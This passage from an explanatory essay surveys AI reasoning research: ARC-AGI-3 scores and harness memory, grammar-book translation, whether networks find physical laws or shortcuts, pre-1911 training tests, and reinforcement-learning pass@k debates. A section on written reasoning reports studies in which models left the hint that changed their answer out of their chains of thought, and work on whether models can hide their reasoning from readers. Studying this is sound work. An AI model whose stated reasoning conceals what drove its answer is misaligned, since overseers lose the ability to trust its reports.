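(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is ten scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as a person, at which point a finished level would earn only 4%. Thinking between actions costs nothing. The formula therefore measures how many observations a player needs, and a model can't do well by trying everything.

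The baseline at launch was also demanding, because it was the second-best result among ten people playing each game for the first time. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the average human tester would have scored about 48% on the public games. A player would get that score by finishing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline.

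### What the model may remember

OpenAI wrote that article in July because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had compared earlier models' reasoning with a written solution to each public game to find where the models went wrong. OpenAI's staff did a similar analysis of Sol and concluded that the harness caused much of the problem.

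The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead let Sol keep its reasoning and replaced the record with a summary when it grew too long, a method OpenAI calls compaction. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

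Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses designed for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He said general settings that any customer can use were fair, even if they differ between companies, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize therefore tested it twice on the private games. In the *Standard harness*, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The *Provider Adapter* also preserved Astra's reasoning between actions, in a form outsiders can't read, and used compaction.

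| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

More reasoning made the tests cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish a game. But memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness. Many news reports, including The Next Web's own first one, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had played in the older harness, which retains less memory. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's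 score.

Live Science describes the adapter as closed to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, since anyone building on OpenAI's models can turn these features on, but a rival's model is limited to what its own maker offers. The Standard harness is therefore better for comparing different companies' models.

The adapter's score seems the fairer measure of what Astra can learn. A person doing a long calculation on paper would do much worse if someone removed the paper after each line and left only a few jottings. Keeping a model's own reasoning is closer to letting it finish its work than to giving it a calculator, so the result is evidence about current methods even in the narrow sense.

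Scores are harder to interpret when a model uses software made for a particular game. In one test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Next Web reports that Nvidia later built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, compared with a score of 30.2% without it. The more knowledge of the games Nvidia's engineers put into the harness, the less credit Claude deserves for that result.

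Astra also learned the games quickly. In the adapter at maximum reasoning, it beat the median human tester on 96% of levels, and Live Science reports that it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt said the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The compact rules Astra wrote for itself probably helped. A player who has noted that grey cells block movement doesn't need to test each one, so one observation can replace dozens. Claude Opus 5 did something similar in July, when it turned some games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

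The critics' prediction of a lasting gap did badly, at least for games. When the games came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. An AGI would have to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does, and not only games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard afterwards. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

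Efficiency in actions is also only one kind of efficiency. Astra takes few actions but uses a lot of computation to choose them. By comparison, ARC Prize estimates that a tester's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, although hiring the tester costs much more.

### A language from one book

Languages are a messier test, since their rules have exceptions and nobody designed them to be solvable. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears on the web, so models can't have learned much of it in training. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave several models material from the linguist Eline Visser's grammar of Kalamang, along with a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked the models to translate new sentences.

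They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters each shared with a reference translation. The models' best scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. Tanzer, who had learned the language from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. Early in 2024 Google reported that its model Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as he did.

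Later in 2024 Seth Aycock and colleagues tested whether the model had learned a language's rules from the book's explanations. They separated the explanations from the example sentences and found that nearly all the improvement in translation came from the examples. A small, ordinary translation program trained on those examples did about as well as a language model with the book. The models were using the grammar more like a phrasebook, finding sentences similar to the one they had to translate.

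In 2025, Chen Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at where models go wrong when they use a grammar book to translate Zhuang, a language of southern China. A model has to find the right rule and then apply it. The models had most trouble finding the rule. Once they had it, they coped with simple rules but struggled with complicated ones. Rewriting the rules as short pieces of code helped with both steps and improved the translation score by 13.1%. This fits what ARC Prize saw in Astra's notes, although Zhang's team supplied the rules and Astra wrote its own.

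Problems from linguistics olympiads are closer to the ARC puzzles. They give a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver must work out enough grammar to translate another. In 2025 Jude Khouja and colleagues replaced the letters in such problems, consistently within each problem, so that the logic stayed the same but a model could no longer recognise the language. Models scored lower on the altered problems. The strange spellings may themselves make a problem harder, but some of the models' earlier success probably came from already knowing something about the language.

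These experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and Astra's progress at games suggests that newer models would do better. The experiments still show why a good translation doesn't prove that a model has learned a rule. Aycock's test, which separated examples from explanations, would be easy to repeat on each new model.

### How much is practice?

A developer can prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) explains that models can't memorise the games because ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden. But 25 games are public, so a developer could study their style and have programmers or other models write thousands of similar ones. The developer could then train a model on these with reinforcement learning, which suits games because a program can check whether the player has finished a level.

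Kamradt himself raised a version of this problem in a 2025 talk. According to a summary by AI Engineer (2025), he said that Pokémon was a poor test of learning because models had already been trained on text about it. A game of a familiar kind poses a milder version of the same problem, because the player may have already learned that walls block movement, keys open doors and the last level combines everything from the earlier ones.

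The best evidence so far concerns Claude Opus 5, which in July raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. It also compares this result with one on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with two other leading models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

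In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It must have recognised the type of game and used what it already knew, instead of learning the rules by playing. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be partly true, because practice at some games may improve reasoning that is useful in others.

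Practice is a poor explanation for some of the other gains. Sol's score on the public games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, without any further training, so some of its apparent failures to learn were due to forgetting. The human testers weren't complete beginners either, since most adults have presumably played a video game.

If Astra had become much better at learning in general, we would expect it to improve on other tests too. Early results were mixed. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, on an index of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It did better than Sol at long pieces of knowledge work, but worse at banking support and at reasoning over long texts. The index also covers knowledge and programming, so it does not separately measure how well a model learns from a few observations.

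Chollet's formula puts practice in the denominator, as part of priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a model gets during the game. Astra's near-perfect score would be extraordinary if OpenAI had trained it on no similar games, but if it trained on a million of them, its intelligence in Chollet's sense could be modest. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth unless OpenAI describes the training.

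The first results on a new kind of test are still informative, because developers haven't had time to prepare for it. In March 2026, the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1%, though OpenAI's experiment suggests that the harness lowered them by discarding the models' earlier reasoning. ARC Prize says it is exploring tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. If models like Astra do well on such a test in its first week, with their reasoning preserved from the start, practice will be a much weaker explanation for their scores.

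## Do models find the underlying law or a shortcut?

A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing out and back. Someone who timed pendulums of many lengths could learn the rule T = 2√L, where T is the time in seconds and L is the length in metres, and it would work well on Earth. The underlying law is T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the strength of gravity. On the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, the rule still gives two seconds for the one-metre pendulum, while the law gives almost five.

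The rule is a shortcut because it matches the law on familiar cases but fails on new ones. Ordinary timing on Earth would not expose it, though very careful timing would, because gravity is about half a percent weaker at the equator than at the poles. Shortcuts do little harm when the next case resembles thousands the learner has already seen. But a machine that draws conclusions from little evidence usually faces a case unlike the earlier ones, where a shortcut is most likely to fail.

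Supporters of scaling expect models to find laws, because a law is usually the most compact way to predict many different cases. On this view, more varied training should make models more likely to learn the law. Those who think current methods lack something essential expect shortcuts, because training rewards correct predictions regardless of how the network reached them. People who hold the third position expect the result to depend on the learner's prior when a law and a shortcut fit the data equally well, as with the falling apple.

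### A network that predicts orbits

Planetary motion makes a good test because astronomers found a pattern that predicts the orbits before they found the law behind it. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predict where a planet will be, but not how its path would change if another star passed close by. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers that case, as well as tides and falling objects.

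In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would get from the first stage to the second. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and turned each system into a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, but it predicted very well. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

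To find out what the network had learned, the researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, then had it predict the forces at the other points. A physicist who knew Newton's law could work these out after seeing the force on a planet at a few points of its orbit, but the network predicted them poorly.

They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems, asking only for the size of the force, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to work out what law the network's answers followed. The right answer was

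F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance at all.

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The examples therefore contained enough information to find the law, at least for a learner that started with the right description of the planets.

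In the board game Othello, the same researchers found a clue to what networks learn instead. They trained a network on lists of moves and then had it reconstruct the board. The board it produced was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept just enough of the board to predict the next move. Other researchers had already found a representation of the board inside such networks, but this result suggests that a network can contain one without relying on it for a new task.

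### Was the test fair?

One possible objection is that a planet's mass can't be inferred from its path. Heavy and light planets follow the same orbit around a much heavier star, but the force on them differs. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the network two force values from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies closer in mass, where each noticeably affects the other's motion. The formula from that network was F ∝ m₁/e^r, which weakens with distance, as gravity does, but is still wrong.

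A bigger problem is that every orbit in the training data was a perfect ellipse, because the researchers left out the planets' pull on each other and generated every path by solving Kepler's equation. Newton's law could not have predicted those orbits any better than Kepler's geometry. Newton also had to explain falling bodies, tides and comets, and he wanted one law for all of them. The experiment shows that excellent prediction doesn't prove that a network has found the law, but it leaves open what the network would have learned from data that Kepler's ellipses could not explain.

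The network was also small and had been trained only on orbits, so the researchers ran a smaller test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the true forces for ten of them labelled only as "outcomes", and had to estimate the rest. Most of the estimates were poor, although all three models could surely have stated Newton's law. Being able to state a law evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when it is relevant. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better, since GPT-6 Astra worked out compact rules for unfamiliar games.

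Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *From Kepler to Newton*. They blame the way the first network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network had no information that bin 3,500 was closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. Liu's team examined the trained network and found that it had rebuilt only a blurry map of space, in which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. The network therefore couldn't represent distances accurately enough to learn a law that depends on them.

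Liu and colleagues therefore gave a new network plain coordinates, adding some noise so that it would learn to correct small errors. They varied how many past positions it received. To find out what it was calculating, they looked for quantities inside the network that matched the force or the dimensions of the ellipse, and scored each match by R², where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions visible | Match with the ellipse | Match with the force |
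|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The standard formula for simulating motion in small steps explains why two positions are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The two known positions provide everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, which comes from gravity. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve without using the law of gravity.

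This result only partly supports the case for scaling. It shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force, but the network given more past positions learned the ellipse instead. That network also predicted better over long stretches, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction alone would therefore favour Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force. The researchers tried two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two, so part of the discovery was built into the design. They also acknowledge that they could find the force inside the network only because they knew what to look for.

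### Programs built to find laws

Programs designed to find laws have done so for years. According to BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?*, a system at Cornell University learned Newton's second law from a swinging pendulum in 2009. In 2019, Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark of MIT published their AI Physicist, which analyzed the motion of a ball through simulated worlds whose regions had different laws.

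The system learned a separate small theory for each region of a world. It then simplified each theory, for example by replacing 1.9999 with 2, merged theories that had the same form, and kept them to try in the next world. Where it found the exact numbers, its squared errors were about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary neural network of similar complexity.

Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu then generated data from 100 formulas in Richard Feynman's physics textbook. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?* reports that their next system recovered all 100. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a system that also found some of the concepts that equations rely on. The system's theories agreed with the textbooks.

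These successes support the critics' view that a learner needs the right prior. The designers knew that a short formula existed and usually supplied the quantities that belonged in it. The systems were also rediscovering known laws from data those laws had generated.

The best-known recent systems have moved away from formulas. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) points out that physics went from predicting patterns to finding equations and then to general principles, while AI has been going the other way. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, often forecasts more accurately than conventional simulations without containing the equations for air flow. The paper divides discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It lists AI examples of the first two, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter,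 but puts only a question mark under the third. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues attribute the move away from formulas to what people have chosen to build, and do not think it is inevitable.

Language models are now very good at physics when someone else supplies the laws. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems and exposed small errors in some of the experts' own solutions. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Yale researchers rechecked 250 answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 genuine physics errors. John Sous, one of the researchers, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. He thinks physics gets interesting when someone meets a confusing phenomenon and builds a model to explain it. He says it is "not clear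 yet" whether AI can run research from start to finish.

### A machine that stops reading in 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a test of that ability. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call it AGI. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports Elon Musk's objection that this describes superintelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception. Musk has a point, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the test.

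The 1911 cutoff is also too late. Einstein realised in 1907 that someone in free fall feels no gravity, and soon afterwards he published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. In 1911 he published a calculation that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the right amount. A system trained on text up to 1911 could therefore read the central idea in Einstein's own words. It would still have to find the geometry and the equations, which took him four more years, but to test the whole discovery, the training data would have to end before 1907.

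The test needs a model trained from scratch on text from before that date, and several groups have begun to build such models. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to forget what came later doesn't reliably remove the knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly related to the question.

The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*. Willison notes that its creators mention Hassabis's question as a possible use for such models, though talkie's training text ends 19 years too late for it. The training text of two smaller models ends earlier, in 1900 for GPT-1900 and in 1913 for TypewriterLM.

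*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a test of whether TypewriterLM and similar models contain information from after their cutoff dates. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The predictions began to get worse around the models' cutoff dates, as expected, but the researchers could not rule out leaks of later information. A footnote by a later editor, or a reprint with the wrong date, could give a model the answer to Hassabis's question.

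For now, a failure would not tell us much either. Talkie was trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Alibaba's Qwen3, and its makers were aiming next for the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Its training text is also only in English, while Einstein read and wrote mostly in German, and one of the main papers on the geometry he needed was in French. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs. That would help, because ten successes in different fields would be harder to attribute to luck or leaks in the training data than a single success.

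### Einstein's jump

Zahavy (2026), a DeepMind researcher, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could not have discovered general relativity, however much earlier text it read. He starts from the same three kinds of inference that separate Cutie from a good detective. Induction could not have produced the theory, he argues, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had explained it with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it needs premises and Einstein had to invent them.

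That leaves abduction, which Zahavy divides into two forms, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. A doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease chooses among existing explanations, and Zahavy accepts that language models can do this. Einstein had to invent an explanation that nobody had put into words. Zahavy thinks Einstein did this by imagining the physical experience of falling, or of standing in an accelerating lift, and that a model trained on text has nothing comparable. But he thinks a current model could plausibly derive the rest if it were given Einstein's assumptions.

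Zahavy is right that the error was small. Mercury travels about 540 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and Newton's theory was wrong by 43 of them, less than one part in ten million. An error that small would have little effect on a network trained to reduce its average error. Astronomers noticed it because it was many times larger than the uncertainty in their measurements. By 1909, eclipse photographs had made Vulcan very unlikely, although some astronomers still thought that dust near the Sun might be responsible.

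Einstein also had a reason unrelated to Mercury to look for a new theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find this kind of contradiction by searching the literature. If so, the AI would have an error to work on even where predictions match observations.

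He expects an AI that looks for simple theories to patch Newton's theory instead of adopting a strange geometry, because the mathematics gets more complicated before it gets simpler. Einstein's route supports this. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, rejected them because of a mistake, and spent two years on worse ones. But this is a reason to think the search is hard, and a system that can run thousands of long attempts at once can follow many unpromising routes.

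Human experts have also preferred to patch a theory rather than replace it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that when the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. The writer Ian Leslie suggests, in response to Zahavy, that great scientists get past this with convictions that guide their search, such as Einstein's belief that the universe is a unified whole. Such a conviction is a prior, and a model could have one too, though it could easily be the wrong one.

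Zahavy's argument is weakest where it moves from Einstein imagining a fall to the claim that a language model can't do the same. Einstein put the idea into a sentence, and people had described falls and lifts long before 1907. The other parts of his theory, including Riemann's geometry, were also in print. Zahavy's evidence about machines includes the orbit experiment and two 2024 papers on models' trouble with arithmetic, which is weak support for calling current systems "structurally incapable". He makes a good case that a system trained only to predict measurements would not have found general relativity, but a much weaker case that no language model could have found it.

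The closest recent attempt concerns quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling Einstein's theory with quantum physics. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal he worked out with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the proposal reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, but that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found problems the AI had caused and another critic, Peter Woit, called the work a "publicity stunt". A person led this project, so even if the theory is right, it won't show that Astra can make the jump alone.

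It may take a long time to find out whether the theory is right. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that Einstein's theory explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about. Physicists also wanted a new prediction, and they had to wait until the 1919 eclipse to test one. A machine with the right theory in 1915 would have had to wait too.

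### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A chain of thought may not show whether a model used a law or a shortcut. A model that writes down Newton's law, puts in the numbers and gets the right force seems to have used the law, but it could have reached the answer in some other way and written steps to fit, as people often do when they explain a decision.

John Pavlus's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how abruptly impressions of AI reasoning have changed, from Apple researchers' report of an "accuracy collapse" on puzzles to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Pavlus considers the science "far from settled". Neither result shows whether the text a model writes causes its answer.

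In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models rely on their written reasoning by tampering with it. Suppose a model works out that 12 boxes of 8 pens make 96 pens, and that at £2 each they cost £192. The experimenters could stop it after the first step and ask for an answer, or change 96 to 86 and see whether the answer became £172. If the answer was still £192, the model probably didn't need the step they had removed or changed.

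The results depended heavily on the questions. On a set of algebra problems, removing the written steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of mostly easier science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The team also replaced the steps with a row of dots of the same length. The model did no better with the dots than when it answered immediately, which suggests that the content of the steps helped, not just the extra computation.

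A model may need the steps in its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out an important reason for choosing it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints about the answer to questions for reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The other chains gave an argument for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it.

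Researchers disagree about how much a model's written steps reveal about its reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University warns against treating the steps as thinking at all. His group trained small networks to solve mazes by writing out a search first, and found that networks trained on searches from the wrong mazes did about as well as networks trained on searches from the right ones. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without written steps, the model struggles to hide what it is doing from someone reading those steps.

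These findings are compatible, because Kambhampati's networks were small and had learned only mazes, while Emmons' team studied large language models on tasks that required written reasoning. The chain of thought is probably more informative on long, difficult problems than on quick judgements. Even so, testing a model on a changed problem is safer than relying on its explanation. A model's explanation may cite the general law of the pendulum when its answer came from a rule that holds only on Earth, and a question about a pendulum on the Moon would show which one it used.

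## Do more training and longer thinking add reasoning ability?

Developers can raise a pretrained model's scores on reasoning tests by training it further with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, or by letting it use more computation on each answer (test-time compute). Researchers disagree about whether these methods extend the range of problems a model can solve or only make it find more often the solutions it could already reach occasionally.

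Supporters of scaling expect more training and longer thinking to carry models past human experts. That is easier to believe if these methods widen the range of what a model can do. If they don't, pretraining has already fixed that range, and critics could make a fairly precise objection that current methods lack a way to find a kind of solution the model has never produced.

### One attempt or 256

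Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving a model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The *base model*, which has not yet had reinforcement learning, solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The trained model is far better by average pass@1, which rises from 6% to 45%, but worse by average pass@256, which falls from 99.7% to 50%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

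Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. They compared open base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

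A model with enough attempts can also guess the right answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had solved six of the hardest AIME problems, and for five of them at least one chain was sound. Programming problems showed the same pattern, though they are much harder to solve by luck because a program has to pass a set of tests.

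*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) repeats the comparison on a small scale. It uses 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the earlier model solved all 29. However, a model that can nearly solve easy problems like these may still be far from solving a research problem.

Even if reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely, it could still improve results a lot. Yue and colleagues tried six versions of the method. In every case, the share of problems the trained model solved in one attempt (pass@1) was more than 40 percentage points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

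### What longer training changes

Yue and colleagues left open whether the trained models would pull ahead with more training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) points out that many experiments stop after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, so they may end before a model has had time to find anything new.

One technical reason for stopping early is that developers often add a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the earlier model. The penalty keeps training stable, but it grows as the model moves further from the copy, until it outweighs the reward for correct answers. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) addressed this by occasionally replacing the frozen copy with a recent one. They claim that long training then uncovers strategies the base model can't reach even with extensive sampling. But long runs can become unstable. *Scaling Up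 RL* (2025) describes one in which scores on programming contests suddenly dropped, and the researchers had to reset the training to continue.

Two studies from 2026 explain how both sides could be right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that a model usually gets about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, p is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which differs from 1 by about a millionth of a billionth. Further training on that problem can't widen the model's range. It can only make the model favour one way of solving the problem, and other solutions, including some to other problems, become rarer. (A single success can be a fluke on a much harder problem, so the estimate is too generous in some cases.)

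In their own experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers on the same set of mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

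Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reproduced this in a network small enough to control completely. They pretrained it to recognise images, using many examples of some classes and few of others, and then rewarded it for correct labels. Training on the rare classes at first widened the range of images it could recognise, but it later began to forget the common classes, and the range narrowed again. A network that started reinforcement learning from random weights, without pretraining, did not lose range in this way.

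The researchers think language models behave similarly. Reinforcement learning changes a language model so little that a linear approximation around the base model describes the result well. The model improves mainly on problems close to those it can already solve. In an unfamiliar kind of puzzle it has little to forget, so new abilities show up in pass@k. In mathematics, where it has already learned a lot from pretraining, forgetting hides the new abilities. This accounts for most of the conflict between Yue's results and ProRL's, though the researchers present it as an explanation of a tendency, and their evidence comes from small models.

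*Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes between applying a known strategy to longer problems and inventing a new strategy. Its researchers taught some models to work through problems only forwards, from the given numbers to the result, others only backwards, and others both ways. After reinforcement learning, the models with one strategy could handle longer problems than they had been taught on, but none invented the other strategy. Their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forwards and 50% for backwards, because each strategy suits only some of the problems. The models with both strategies learned which to use.

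New strategies therefore mostly have to come from outside the model's own sampling. Yue and colleagues found that when a model learned from chains of thought written by a stronger model, its pass@k rose above the base model's at every k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds search as another source, since it also shows the model solutions it would not have sampled by itself. The same network can therefore learn to solve more problems when it is shown better attempts, which suggests that the limit lies in how models explore rather than in the network.

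The distinction between the two readings matters less on long problems than the dispute implies. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a base model picks the right next step half the time. It will find the whole proof about once in 10^30 attempts, so for practical purposes it can't. If reinforcement learning raises the chance to 99% per step, the model will find the proof 37% of the time. Strictly speaking, the training has only made an existing solution more likely, but in practice the model can now find a proof that it couldn't before. Something like this may have happened in the large models behind the year's proofs. Outsiders can't check, because the studies of pass@k use small open models and the companies don't publish equivalent figures for their own models.

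### Many answers, one choice

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model can use extra test-time compute: working longer on one answer, writing many complete answers and choosing one, and exploring partial answers while dropping the unpromising ones. The first is simple to organise, but a model that misreads the question at the start has to detect the error itself. The second gives the model a fresh start each time, but it requires a way to choose among the answers.

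The simplest way to choose among a model's answers is to take the most common one. The right answer will win easily if the model reaches it in 30% of its attempts and the rest are scattered over dozens of different mistakes. But if 40% of the attempts contain the same mistake, that mistake will win, and more attempts will make this more certain.

A checker does better, but only as well as its own error rate allows. Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, the checker accepts every right answer, and it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

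p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 1% of attempts are right (p = 1%) and the checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones (f = 2%), then 34% of accepted answers are right. A thousand more attempts wouldn't change that share, because they would produce right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Cutting f to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

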